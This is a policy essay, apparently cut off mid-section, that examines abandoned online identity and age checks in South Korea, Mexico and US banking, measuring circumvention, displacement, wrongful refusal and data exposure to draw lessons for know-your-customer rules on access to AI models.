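# Abandoned online identity and age checks, and what they teach about know-your-customer rules for AI

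## What an identity check is for, and how to tell whether it works

An identity check is any step that ties a person or a company to official proof of who they are before a provider gives them a service. Banks run one when a customer opens an account. An age check establishes only whether a user is above a set age, using a document, an estimate from a picture of the face, a payment card or some other means. Since the 2000s several governments have ordered websites, phone companies and game publishers to run one or the other, but South Korea's real-name rule for online comments, Mexico's registers of mobile phone users and Britain's age checks for pornography sites all ended or never began. In 2026 companies and governments are introducing similar checks for access to the most capable AI models and the computing power used to train them.

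Providers run these checks for two reasons. Some checks protect the person named on the document, as when a tax office makes sure that the woman asking for a rebate is not an impostor. Others protect third parties from the customer, as when a bank tries to keep out a money launderer or a website tries to keep out a child. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the rulebook of the US standards agency NIST, covers both purposes: it mentions access to sensitive government services, and also accountability for dangerous acts such as changing the rate at which a dam releases water. The owner of a document wants the first kind of check to succeed, but may willingly lend a valid document to someone the second kind is meant to keep out.

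### The steps of a check

Someone opening an account online first claims a name, date of birth and address. The provider asks for evidence, usually a photographed passport or driving licence, and checks whether the document is genuine and whether its details agree with an official source. The applicant then takes a live picture of their face, and software compares it with the portrait on the document. Without that comparison, the provider would know only that such a person exists and that the applicant has obtained that person's document. If the checks succeed, the provider opens an account, creates a record and ties a password or phone to the account.

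Governments divide this work differently. *How to check someone's identity* (2026), from the British government's digital identity office, OfDIA, adds checks on whether the claimed identity has left traces over time and whether fraudsters are likely to be using it. An organisation may skip both if it scores higher on the other parts. NIST has three levels of strictness. The lowest requires only one piece of evidence and makes a face comparison optional, while the highest requires a trained agent, an on-site session and a biometric sample such as a face image or fingerprint.

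Under the NIST rules, the provider keeps an account record from enrolment until the account closes. It lists the type and issuer of the identity document, the methods used, the details the provider confirmed and any consent to the use of biometrics.

The decision to accept a customer's identity lasts as long as the account does, which is a weakness because a later login shows only that somebody holds the password or the phone. Confidence in the original check can also fall over time, as OfDIA points out, for instance when a provider learns that a document had already been stolen when it was accepted. Repeating the check is the obvious remedy, but it is unpopular. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, proposed that banks need no longer collect details of a company's owners each time the company opens another account. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to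 Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change on the grounds that the repetition adds little value and much friction. That is probably right for banks, which also monitor transactions. A provider that checks a customer once and does no later monitoring lacks that safeguard if the customer hands the account to someone else.

### Who someone is, and one fact about them

OfDIA defines an identity as a combination of attributes, which are single pieces of information such as age, name, address or a fingerprint. One attribute is not usually enough to tell one person from another, which is an advantage when a rule depends on only one, such as age or nationality. A pornography site, for example, has to learn that a visitor is over 18 but doesn't need the visitor's name.

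Evidence of one attribute tends to reveal others. A passport shown to prove age also shows a name, a nationality and a number. Even a British proof-of-age card gives the holder's name, and OfDIA lists it among the evidence for a full identity. So an age check by document is in practice an identity check, unless an intermediary looks at the document and passes on only a yes or a no. Temoshok and colleagues suggest that kind of answer for Social Security numbers, so that fewer companies handle the number itself. The intermediary still sees the document, however, and a provider that never learned a name cannot compare it with a list of suspects or recognise a banned user who returns with a new account. A single attribute is therefore enough for keeping children out, but close to useless for finding a particular criminal.

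### Where the duty comes from

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a provider to identify its customers, judge their risk and keep or report records. Such rules developed in banking to combat money laundering, in which criminals pass their proceeds through ordinary accounts to hide where the money came from. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report to the government. After the attacks of September 2001, the Patriot Act led to a 2003 rule, issued by the US Treasury and the bank regulators, on identifying every new customer. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the current text. A bank must obtain a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number before it opens an account. It must then verify these details, using documents or other means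 such as a credit agency's files, until it can form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It must also compare the customer with government lists of terrorists, keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes, and have a procedure for refusing, closing or reporting an account when verification fails. US officials later modelled customer checks by cloud companies, which rent out computing power, on this rule.

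### Why a rule about a few reaches everyone

Such rules target small groups, but a provider has to check every visitor to find them, because a child, a foreigner and a criminal look like anyone else to a web server. It must ask adults to show that they are adults in order to keep out children, and citizens to show that they are citizens in order to treat foreigners differently. A US bank, for example, takes a taxpayer number from an American but may accept a passport number from anyone else, so it must first establish which kind of applicant each person is. To use a list of suspects, the provider needs everyone's name to check against it. In the eCFR text, the sample notice that US banks may post in their lobbies gives the purpose as fighting terrorist funding and money laundering, but the check covers "each person who opens an account".

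The burden of a check therefore grows with the number of lawful users, while its benefit can grow only with the number of users it targets. A provider can reduce this burden by sorting people with a lighter check first, such as a facial age estimate that sends only those who look young on to a document check. It can also use tiered access, which gives everyone the ordinary functions and requires proof of identity only for the riskier ones. Banking has a version of this. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025) lists tiered customer checks among the tools that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international standard-setter on money laundering, offers to regulators and providers. Sorting reduces the burden for most people, though everyone still has to go through the sorting step.

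### Four measures

Regimes can be compared on four measures, whether they cover a comment section or a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time).

Circumvention means getting past a check while still using the checked service. Temoshok and colleagues list the technical methods: a fake licence, a stolen passport, an invented person with a credit history, an applicant tricked into sending documents to a false employer, and a deepfake video fed into the system in place of the camera feed. They regard every type of remote check as vulnerable in some way to deepfake video fed in like this. Under their standard, document software may accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and still comply. The simplest methods need no forgery. A parent or friend lends an identity, or the user turns on a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place so that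 the user appears to be somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

Displacement means moving to another service that does not run the check. American banks raised this concern in 1999 about a proposed KYC rule. They expected to lose customers unless the rule covered the whole financial industry, according to *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999) from the FDIC, a US bank supervisor. Displacement matters if the other service is equivalent. A teenager who leaves a checked site for an unchecked one with the same videos has lost nothing, and may now be using a worse site.

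Wrongful refusal means turning away a user whom the rule was not meant to exclude. Under the NIST standard, software may reject up to one in ten genuine documents and fail to match up to one in a hundred genuine faces. If the two kinds of error are independent, a system at both limits would turn back about 11% of honest applicants at the first attempt (1 − 0.9 × 0.99). A good system should do much better. Temoshok and colleagues also recommend having trained staff who can review failed cases. The people they list as likely to need this help include people with disabilities, older and homeless people, those without a bank account, victims of identity theft, and anyone who cannot obtain the papers. Similarly, FATF finds that most people excluded from finance are shut out by cost or by a lack of formal documents, according to The Paypers' *FATF updates guidance on financial inclusion and AML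 measures*. OfDIA warns that a check stricter than the risk warrants makes exclusion worse.

A provider can also refuse people through a blanket withdrawal, cutting off everyone, or a whole lawful group, because it cannot or will not run the check. A count of failed checks misses these refusals because no applicant fails a check. It also misses people who give up halfway because they would rather not photograph their passport.

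The last measure is the exposure of stored data. Thieves can steal records, so Temoshok and colleagues advise collecting as little as possible. An authority can also find a new use for the system that collects the data. The 2026 FinCEN proposal confirms that banks may ask a company's owners about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. The proposal follows the White House's May executive order, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026). WilmerHale advised banks to proceed carefully, because a later administration might examine whether they had passed information to immigration enforcement. The check began as a defence against money laundering, and a customer who answered its questions in 2016 could hardly have foreseen being asked about immigration status.

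### Putting the measures together

Circumvention and displacement combine into a single figure, the share of targeted users whom a check really excludes:

share really excluded = (1 − share who circumvent) × (1 − share of those stopped who find an equivalent elsewhere)

The second share counts only people the check has stopped, so the multiplication is exact even if the two behaviours are related.

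As an invented example, suppose a service has 1,000,000 lawful users and 100 whom the rule targets. If 40% of the targeted users get around the check and half of the remaining 60 find an equivalent service elsewhere, the check excludes 30 people. If it also wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful users, it turns away 10,000 people, more than 300 for each targeted person it excludes. The provider would also hold records on the other 990,000 lawful users, a drawback that the formula leaves out.

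Suppose the provider buys a check that nobody can get past. If displacement stays at 50%, it excludes 50 of the 100 people. If the provider instead keeps the leaky check, and other services adopt the same rule so that displacement falls to 10%, it excludes 54. When people can go elsewhere, there is a limit to what spending on better scanners can achieve, and a stricter scanner will probably refuse more honest people as well.

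The formula counts how many people a check keeps out without weighing how much harm each would have done. The 30 people kept out in the example are likely to be the least determined of the 100, because the determined ones borrowed a passport or went elsewhere. That may be fine for a rule about children, since most children are not very determined and much of the point is to keep out the casual majority. But if a rule is meant to stop a handful of capable criminals, they are likely to be among the 70 it misses. The acceptable number of wrongful refusals also depends on what the check prevents. Wrongly refusing 10,000 people would be absurd if it only kept 30 teenagers off a game, but perhaps tolerable if it stopped one person from building a weapon.

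Real regimes rarely supply such clean inputs. For example, a jump in VPN subscriptions after a rule starts comes from both the people the rule targets and adults who dislike showing identification, so attributing the whole jump to the target group would overstate how much that group circumvents the rule.

### What counts as abandoned

An abandoned rule is one that a court struck down, lawmakers repealed, or the government dropped before it took effect. How a rule ended affects what we can learn from it. A court may strike down a rule on privacy or free speech grounds whether or not it worked. For a rule that never took effect, there are forecasts and objections but no cases of circumvention to count.

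US banking regulators also abandoned an identity rule. In December 1998 four of them proposed that banks should establish each customer's identity, sources of money and expected transactions, watch for transactions that did not fit, and report suspicious ones. The FDIC alone received 254,394 comments, of which 105 were in favour. Private citizens objected mainly to the invasion of privacy, and many doubted that the rule would prevent laundering. Banks objected to the expense, especially for small banks. The regulators withdrew the proposal in a joint statement on 23 March 1999 (OCC, 1999). By the US Treasury's count, the proposal for the 2003 customer identification rule, which left out sources of money and expected transactions, drew about 500 comments. Nobody had tested the 1998 version in the meantime, but the political mood had changed after September 2001.

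## South Korea's real-name rule for online comments, 2004–2012

South Korea required identity checks for online comments from 2007 until August 2012, when its Constitutional Court struck down the requirement. Unlike the American banking proposal of 1998, the rule lasted long enough for researchers to compare comments written before and after it. They disagree about how much abuse it prevented, largely because they counted different comments.

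### How the rule grew

In South Korea's 2002 presidential election, online supporters' clubs and news sites helped bring out young voters for the winner, while rumours and defamation spread through the same channels. Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, trace the real-name rule to that campaign. The National Assembly added an identity check to election law in 2004 and revised the text in 2005, which many accounts give as the rule's first year. The law required news sites to confirm the real name of anyone who posted for or against a party or candidate during a campaign. Lyou, in *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*, suspects that politicians also wanted some control over the growing influence of online media.

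Pressure for a wider rule came from attacks on private people. In 2005 a passenger on the Seoul subway photographed a woman who had refused to clean up after her dog and posted the pictures. Within days strangers had identified her and were looking for her relatives. A series of celebrity suicides followed. Many people blamed them on malicious comments, and politicians of both main parties backed a law (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). The amended law dates from 26 January 2007. It took effect on 27 July and covered 35 companies and 1,150 public bodies, according to *제한적 본인확인제 본격 시행* (2007), a Korean notice published soon after the launch. The companies were web portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 visitors a day, and news sites with at least 200,000.

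In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold by decree to 100,000 visitors a day for every kind of site. The number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153, then to 167 in 2010, before falling to 146 in 2011. The digital rights network APC links the expansion to the 2008 protests against beef imports, when criticism of the government spread quickly online. The journalism institute Poynter (2012) links it to the suicide of a national figure after online slander. Both events happened in 2008, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Protecting people from insults is easier to defend than watching critics of a trade deal, but the same identity check can be used for either.

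### How the check worked

Every South Korean resident has a resident registration number of 13 digits. The first six give the date of birth and the seventh gives the sex and the century of birth. In numbers issued before October 2020, the next four digits identify the place of registration and the twelfth is a serial digit. The last is a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the other twelve:

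check digit = (11 − S mod 11) mod 10

where S is the sum of the first twelve digits after multiplying them by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. This catches typing mistakes, but it does not catch fraud, because a short program can produce any number of false ones that pass. A website therefore had to ask somebody with real records whether a given name and number belonged together.

Websites usually checked a user's identity through a credit bureau. The user typed a name and a resident registration number, the website passed them on, and the bureau replied whether they matched. Some bureaus also used a mobile phone or credit card number. The decree also allowed digital certificates, faxes and visits in person, but hardly anyone used them, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2023),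 an English translation of the 2012 ruling. After a match, the user could post under a nickname. Other readers never saw the real name, but the website could find it.

The website had to keep the identity record for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterwards, which meant indefinitely if nobody deleted the post. Investigators could ask a company for a user's name, number and address without going to a judge. If a site failed to run the check, the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, first issued an order and could then fine it up to 30 million won, very roughly $30,000. The commission applied the rule only to people who posted, although the wording of the law covered readers too. It also left out blogs, personal pages, members-only sites and social networks, which it regarded as private.

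The check did not compare faces, so a teenager who knew his father's number could pass it, and so could anyone who had bought a list of stolen names and numbers.

### Whether abuse fell

Critics most often quote the regulator's own count. Malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and 0.9 percentage points less in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). Poynter gives the fall as 0.9%, but 0.9 points off 13.9 is a reduction of about 6%. The count may still understate the rule's effect. In October 2007, two months after the launch, the ministry then in charge announced that malicious comments had already fallen, especially those with severe swearing. If the regulator took its 2007 sample after July, its baseline already includes that early fall. Two yearly figures are also too few to separate the rule's effect from that of whatever else people were angry about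 in those years.

Cho and Kim's study was better designed. They collected posts from 2005 to 2010 on two political forums, one on a large portal where people used nicknames and one on a newspaper's site that had always displayed real names. They searched them for 34 swear words and compared the 60 days before the rule with the 60 days after it. As a control, they made the same comparison around the end of July 2006, when there was no rule.

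| Share of posts with a swear word | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 (rule begins) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no rule) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 (rule begins) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no rule) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, swearing fell by 1.45 points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points over the same weeks of 2006. Cho and Kim concluded that the rule had worked where it made people easier to trace, and had changed nothing on the real-name forum, where everyone could already see the names. That is a reasonable reading, but swearing on the real-name forum fell by 1.71 points in the summer of 2006, when there was no rule. That forum is smaller and its figures vary more, yet a swing of that size makes it hard to rule out other causes, such as a change in the news, for the drop on the nickname forum.

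Over six-month periods, the fall on the nickname forum was larger, from 5.58% to 3.26%. I would give this result less weight because the later period included the December 2007 presidential election, and monthly posts more than doubled, from about 18,000 to 44,000. Many of the people writing after the rule had not written before it.

The fall in posts with swear words came mostly from people who posted a lot. Those with more than 15 posts a month accounted for 57% of it (173 of 305 posts a month), and the share of their posts with a swear word roughly halved, from 2.11% to 1.03%. People who posted once a month swore in a far larger share of their posts, and the rule reduced that share proportionally less, from 19% to 16%.

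Cho and Kim then followed individuals, and the effect disappeared. Of 199 people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the rule, 31.7% swore again in the month after it. In 2006, with no rule, 30.2% of 378 such people swore again. Their regression compares light and heavy commenters from 2007 separately with all the commenters of 2006 combined. It seems to show light commenters improving and heavy ones getting worse, the opposite of what the paper's abstract says. But this pattern would appear without any law, because somebody who posts twenty times a month has more chances to swear again than somebody who posts once.

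Known offenders might not have changed their behavior, since most large Korean sites already matched names and numbers when people signed up. Existing members did not have to do anything in July 2007, and the change for them was mainly the publicity.

Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, studied DC Inside, a popular community site. Slander and swearing fell only in replies to abusive posts, which suggests that fewer people joined in once a quarrel had started. People also wrote less and deleted more. Heavy users, who posted more than five times a day, became rarer and light users more common. Light users were more abusive, so this shift could have hidden some improvement within each group. It also means that the site lost some of its better-behaved regulars. By Cho and Kim's account, the study covered only ten days on either side of the rule's launch, so the changes may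 have been a brief reaction to the news.

The least favourable result for the rule comes from its last months. The regulator announced in December 2011 that it would phase the rule out, and some news sites stopped checking identities before others. In *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, Cho and Kwon (2015) compared 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the spring 2012 election campaign. On the five sites that still checked identities, 18.1% of comments contained abuse, against 11.5% on the other 21. The gap was small among light commenters (15.4% against 12.6%) and large among heavy ones (18.5% against 7.2%).

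Cho and Kwon's comparison does not show that the identity check made people ruder. They assumed that sites kept or dropped the check more or less at random, but they studied only five sites, and a newspaper with a quarrelsome readership may have had its own reasons to keep it. Their other finding is probably more useful. Abuse was less common among people who commented through a social network account, at 10.7% against 17.0%, and the difference was clearest among moderate commenters. Those commenters' friends could see what they wrote, whereas the identity check identified commenters only to the site and the police. *The More Social Cues, The Less Trolling?* (Cho and Acquisti, 2013) also compared account types by how identifiable they made the commenter, so it bears on visible identity rather than on the rule itself.

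Abusive comments probably fell slightly on some forums at first, but there is little sign that the drop lasted or that it included comments from people who were already abusive.

### Borrowed numbers and foreign sites

Nobody seems to have counted how many people commented under someone else's number. The court treated this practice as an obvious weakness in the rule, since an abuser using a borrowed name and number is as hard to find as one using a borrowed computer.

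Google was the best-known company to refuse to run the check. In April 2009 it switched off YouTube uploads and comments for all users whose country setting was South Korea, instead of collecting their identities. Users could restore both functions just by choosing another country in their settings. Google defended the decision on its Korean blog as a matter of free expression, while accepting that expression has limits and that courts and governments should set them.

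After the protests of 2008, some government critics moved their email, blogs and discussions from domestic sites to foreign services, which people called "cyber-asylum". Han and Kim (2011), in *인터넷실명제와 우회로의 선택*, a Korean study of ways around the rule, judged the movement small. Moving meant giving up a familiar site in one's own language, along with friends and a reputation. But the few who moved were the most active debaters, whom others followed. In Han and Kim's survey of 683 people who read or wrote about politics online, the more active participants were more opposed to the rule. Opinions of the rule were associated with willingness to self-censor or move elsewhere, but the survey measured intentions, so it cannot show how many people did either.

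Website owners got around the rule by letting readers comment through social media accounts. In April 2010 the technology news site Bloter.net closed its comment board when the regulator added it to the list of covered sites. Three months later it reopened comments through Facebook and similar accounts. By March 2011 about 110 organisations had adopted such "social comments", and the regulator decided not to apply the rule to them for the time being. Its official reason was that social networks are private communication. Han and Kim add a more practical reason: the regulator would have had to impose the check on Facebook and Twitter, and had no means of doing so. They attribute the drop in covered sites, from 167 to 146, to this workaround.

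The check shut out some people who had done nothing wrong. Foreigners and Koreans living abroad often had no resident registration number, so they could not comment on sites that relied on the credit bureaus. These wrongful refusals resulted from the check's design, so making it more accurate would not have reduced them.

### The SK Communications breach

On 28 July 2011 SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, disclosed that hackers had taken the records of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, user IDs, email addresses and phone numbers, as well as passwords and resident registration numbers in encrypted form.

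The breach was less closely connected to the real-name rule than critics suggested when they took it as proof of the rule's danger. Nate had been on the list of covered sites since 2007, but portals had been collecting resident registration numbers for years before the rule. The decree required them to keep information about the identity check, which need not have included the number itself. The rule did, however, give large sites a legal duty to hold identity records at a time when they should have been getting rid of them.

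South Koreans could easily replace a stolen password, but until 2017 they could not normally change a leaked resident registration number. Each leak of readable names and numbers also weakened every other check that relied on matching the two, because impostors could use the leaked pairs to pass.

### The ruling of 23 August 2012

Three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites brought the case in January 2010. Media Today, a news site that the regulator had just added to its list, also filed a complaint. All eight judges ruled for them.

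The judges held that freedom of expression includes the freedom to speak anonymously, and that the rule restricted this freedom by making people identify themselves to the site before posting. They found that it also restricted the sites' press freedom and people's control over their personal data. They rejected the claim that the identity check amounted to censorship, because it applied regardless of a post's content. They then used a four-step test to decide whether the restriction was proportionate.

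*Aim.* Preventing abuse, defamation and illegal content is a legitimate purpose, and so is helping victims to find out who harmed them.

*Suitability.* The rule passed this step too, because the check could contribute to that purpose. People who know that the authorities can identify them may take more care over what they write, and a stored identity makes it easier to claim damages.

The rule failed the least-restriction test because police could already trace many abusers through internet addresses, sites could remove or block posts, and victims could sue or press charges. The judges noted that the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan managed without such a check. They also found the rule too broad, because its wording covered people who only read, the regulator picked sites using visitor estimates of doubtful accuracy, and sites could end up keeping records forever. In the judges'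 view, the rule served the convenience of investigators and treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

*Balance.* The rule also failed this step, in which the judges weighed its benefits against its harms. Research submitted by the regulator itself showed no significant fall in defamatory and insulting posts. Users could move to foreign sites or social networks, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage. People unsure of what was illegal would keep quiet, foreigners could not post, and stored identities might leak or be used for other purposes.

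Only the last step depends on how much abuse the rule prevented. Even if the judges had accepted Cho and Kim's more favourable figures, the rule would still have failed the least-restriction test. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that identity checks do not work, and stronger evidence about what a court will accept when a check covers everyone and ordinary policing is available. The judges found the check suitable in principle but of little effect in practice, and they attributed much of that difference to displacement.

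On the same day, the court dismissed a separate complaint about the law that let investigators ask companies for user data. The judges reasoned that the law had no binding force to challenge because companies did not have to comply. PSPD, the civic group behind the complaint, therefore called on portals to stop handing over the data in *Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012).

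### The case for the rule

The regulator told the court that the check was mild because it never showed anyone's name to the public, applied only when a person chose to post on an open board, and was meant to verify people, not to gather data about them. *A study on an identification system*, a Korean law article written while the rule was in force, argues that the rule was a reasonable limit on a right that is not absolute, and that abuse had fallen without people being silenced. Supporters also argued that online attacks spread too fast for later remedies to help much. That is the strongest answer to the alternatives the court listed, since nearly all of them apply only after someone has published the abuse.

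The debate revived in 2019 after another celebrity's death. In *인터넷 실명제*, Son and Jeong (2019) argued opposite sides in paired essays. Jeong, a law professor, pointed out that the court had struck down one method, matching resident registration numbers on private sites, and that lawmakers could choose another. He thought it kinder to make people sign their names than to let them write freely and then prosecute them. He also cited a poll from that October in which 69.5% of South Koreans favoured real names for comments and 24% opposed them.

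Son, a lawyer at the civil liberties group Open Net, replied that major portals still checked identities indirectly at sign-up, yet abuse had continued. She also cited a 2017 survey in which only about 8% of people had posted a comment or forum message in the previous three months. Most of those who supported the check in the poll would therefore rarely have had to go through it. The people with most to lose from it, such as whistleblowers and members of minorities, are too few to change a poll's result.

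Industry representatives objected to a new rule, telling ETNews that it would change little for the big portals but would force smaller services to install a check they did not have. In 2021 a parliamentary subcommittee nevertheless passed a "semi-real-name" bill, which would have made sites display commenters' user IDs. Civil liberties groups quoted in Asia Economy's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?* argued that sites required to display IDs would also have to issue them, and so collect the identities behind them.

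### What survived

The 2012 ruling removed the check only from private websites. The election rule, from which the wider rule had grown, stayed in force for more than eight years after that. The court upheld it in July 2015, reasoning that false rumours on a news site could quickly distort a vote, and that the rule applied only during campaigns and only to posts for or against a party or candidate. The court reversed itself in January 2021, in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). It found the terms of the rule clear enough, but held that the rule violated the rights to anonymous speech, control over personal data and freedom of the press, the same three rights as in 2012.

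Checks on the message boards of public bodies survived. The Constitutional Court upheld them in 2022 by five votes to four, reasoning that such boards differ from ordinary forums (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*). The difference also matters in practice, because someone who dislikes the check on a city council's website can post their complaint on a private site instead.

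Other identity checks never depended on the comment rule. Game companies used the same resident registration numbers to enforce a night-time ban on players under 16, and phone companies had to identify their subscribers. The phone companies then took over much of the identity checking that credit bureaus had done. An amendment that took effect in August 2012, days before the ruling, barred most online services from collecting resident registration numbers, and at the end of that year the regulator approved the three mobile carriers to check identities.

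A user now enters a name, date of birth, sex and phone number. The carrier checks these against its subscriber records and sends a code to the phone. The website learns that the person is real without seeing the resident registration number. It can also receive a scrambled identifier that stays the same whenever that person signs up, so it can recognise a banned user who comes back. This is a better check than matching a name to a registration number, because an impostor needs the victim's phone as well as the victim's details. But it is only as reliable as the carrier's records of who bought the SIM card.

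## Mexico's registers of mobile phone users, 2009–2022

Mexico has tried three times to link each mobile line to an identified owner. The targets were kidnappers and extortionists, who have far more to lose from being identified than people who post rude comments, and will go to more trouble to avoid it. The first register, RENAUT, dates from 2009, and Congress later repealed it. The Supreme Court struck down the second, PANAUT, in 2022. The regulator estimates that a third is now about 90% complete.

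### The first register

The Interior Ministry ran RENAUT and tied each line to its user's CURP, the code that identifies a person in Mexico's population registry. Anyone who knows a person's full name, date of birth, sex and state of birth can work out most of that person's CURP. On its own, the code is therefore easy for someone else to use, like the South Korean resident registration number.

The main official account of how RENAUT ended comes from INAI, the national privacy and transparency institute, which opposed the register's successor. INAI gave this account to the Supreme Court (SCJN) in the case decided in *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y su acumulada 86/2021* (2022). According to INAI, Congress repealed the rules because people distrusted the register and because it had proved ineffective against kidnapping and extortion. INAI added that someone had breached the databases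 and sold the data.

INAI was arguing a case, and in that passage it gave neither the number of lines registered nor a count of extortion calls before and after. Its account is good evidence that the government abandoned RENAUT, but much weaker evidence of why the register failed. Criminals may have used other people's codes, stolen phones or unregistered lines, each of which would need a different fix. Crime totals alone could not explain the failure either, since extortion can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to phone records.

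The reported sale is more worrying, because a list that matches names to phone numbers is as useful to an extortionist choosing whom to call as it is to the police. When Congress debated the second register, experts at a public forum warned that organised crime could use it.

### Biometrics for a phone line

A decree of 16 April 2021 created PANAUT and told the telecoms regulator, the IFT, to run it. Lawmakers argued that kidnappers and extortionists worked remotely with disposable phones, so investigators could not locate a line or identify its owner. With a register, the police could look up the number used in a crime.

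Under PANAUT, nobody could use a line without registering, and registration required much more than a code. Justice González's concurring opinion lists the required data as the holder's full name, nationality, photo identity document number, CURP, home address and biometric data. The court's plain-language summary, *Padrón de personas usuarias de telefonía celular (PANAUT)* (SCJN, 2025), gives fingerprints and facial recognition as examples of the biometrics.

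Biometrics would have made it harder to register a line with someone else's code, but they wouldn't have stopped an extortionist from stealing a registered phone, paying someone else to register one or calling from a foreign SIM card. The chief justice, Arturo Zaldívar, thought that compulsory biometrics would only lead to more phone thefts, Vocero reported. If he was right, evading the check would have harmed the people whose phones were stolen, some of whom might then have had to explain to the police why their line had been used for a ransom call.

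INAI also compared the size of the register with the size of the problem. Mexicans reported 8,380 cases of extortion in 2020, which INAI put at 0.0068% of mobile lines. The pleading gives the number of lines as 22 million, evidently a slip, because the percentage works only with about 123 million:

8,380 ÷ 123,377,078 ≈ 0.0068%

This measure is rough, because many victims never report extortion and one line can be used for hundreds of calls. But even if the true number of lines used for extortion were a hundred times higher, more than 99% of registered lines would not have been used for it. INAI also objected that PANAUT covered contract lines, although INAI said criminals overwhelmingly used prepaid ones.

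The IFT, the agency that was supposed to build the register, brought its own challenge, arguing that the task went against its constitutional mandate.

### Why the court struck it down

The judges first found that PANAUT interfered strongly with privacy. The register covered every person and company with a mobile line, in a country with 98 lines for every 100 inhabitants. The decree set no limit on how long the state could keep the data, so the judges assumed it would do so indefinitely. They also noted that nobody could meaningfully consent, because the alternative was to go without a phone.

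The judges then applied two tests. The ordinary one, for names and other general personal data, has the same four steps as the South Korean court's. The strict one, for intimate and sensitive data such as biometrics, requires a compelling aim, a close link between the measure and that aim, and the least restrictive means available. The judges accepted that investigating crime was a legitimate aim that could justify collecting data without consent. But they also cited the UN human rights commissioner's view that trying to find a few people among many is not justification enough, and that a court must also consider how the search affects everyone else.

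The SCJN struck down PANAUT mainly because equally suitable measures could protect public safety with less harm to privacy, as its notice of 25 April 2022 explained (SCJN, 2022). INAI had pointed to the existing rules, which required carriers to help investigators and let a judge order them to hand over data on particular suspects. Nine judges voted to strike down the whole scheme, according to a separate opinion by Justice Ríos Farjat. Mexico City's human rights commission, the CDHCM (2022), welcomed the decision and repeated its view that nobody had shown a causal link between registration and lower crime.

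South Korea's court had struck down the real-name rule for much the same reason ten years earlier. The Korean judges could draw on five years of experience with the rule, but PANAUT never operated, so there were no cases of circumvention to count.

The main ground was the ordinary test, so the biometrics were not the only problem. A register without fingerprints is easier to defend, but its supporters must still explain why police need everyone's details in advance.

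### Registration returns

A new telecoms law revived the registration duty in 2025, and registration opened on 9 January 2026 under a new regulator, the CRT. Congress had by then abolished INAI and the IFT, the two public bodies that had challenged PANAUT. Users must link each number to a CURP or valid official identification, online or at their carrier's customer centre, according to Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026). PANAUT's list of requirements was longer. The carriers built the registration platforms, in only 30 days according to critics quoted in Almomento's *¡Desata alarma filtración de datos!*. Those critics called for a delay after a data leak and argued that the government should not see the data without a court order or an open criminal case.

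When the CRT extended the deadline on 25 June, it admitted that the process was going more slowly than planned, according to Diario de Yucatán's *CRT anuncia prórroga para el registro de líneas telefónicas en México* (2026). *Amplían fecha límite para registro de líneas* (Valencia, 2026) reports that only 39% of numbers were linked at that point. The magazine Selecciones put the number of linked lines at 63 million, 40.2 million of them prepaid. The CRT then staggered the deadlines from August to December by the last digit of the phone number.

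After the first of these deadlines, the carriers suspended about 2.5 million lines, according to Calibre800's *Suspenden alrededor de 2.5 millones de lineas moviles; CRT preve reactivarlas* (2026). A suspended line can still reach emergency numbers and receive earthquake alerts. By early November, 424,429 suspended lines were working again, at most about a sixth of that first group, according to El Imparcial's *La CRT reporta que 9.4 millones de líneas telefónicas terminadas en 5* (2026). The rest presumably include lines on forgotten SIM cards and lines belonging to people who switched numbers or could not manage the registration, and perhaps some used by criminals. The figures do not separate these groups, so nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful refusal.

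By 5 December users had linked 107,828,727 lines, or 89.9% of the target, according to El Imparcial's *CRT reporta 107,828,727 líneas celulares vinculadas en México al 5 de diciembre* (2026). The target is just under 120 million lines and no longer includes about 25 million disused ones. The share falls to 69% if measured against the 157.1 million active lines that the consultancy CIU estimated Mexico had at the end of June. CIU's total probably includes lines that nobody uses any more, while the official total may leave out lines whose owners gave them up to avoid registering.

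Linked lines also outnumber Mexico's 103.2 million mobile users, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). Some users may still be unregistered, since one person or company can hold several lines. Neither number shows whether the name on a line belongs to the person making the calls.

### What a fake account costs

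The best evidence in favour of phone registration comes from the market for fake accounts. Most online platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive those codes for customers who want accounts in bulk. If registration makes SIM cards harder to get, the sellers' prices should rise.

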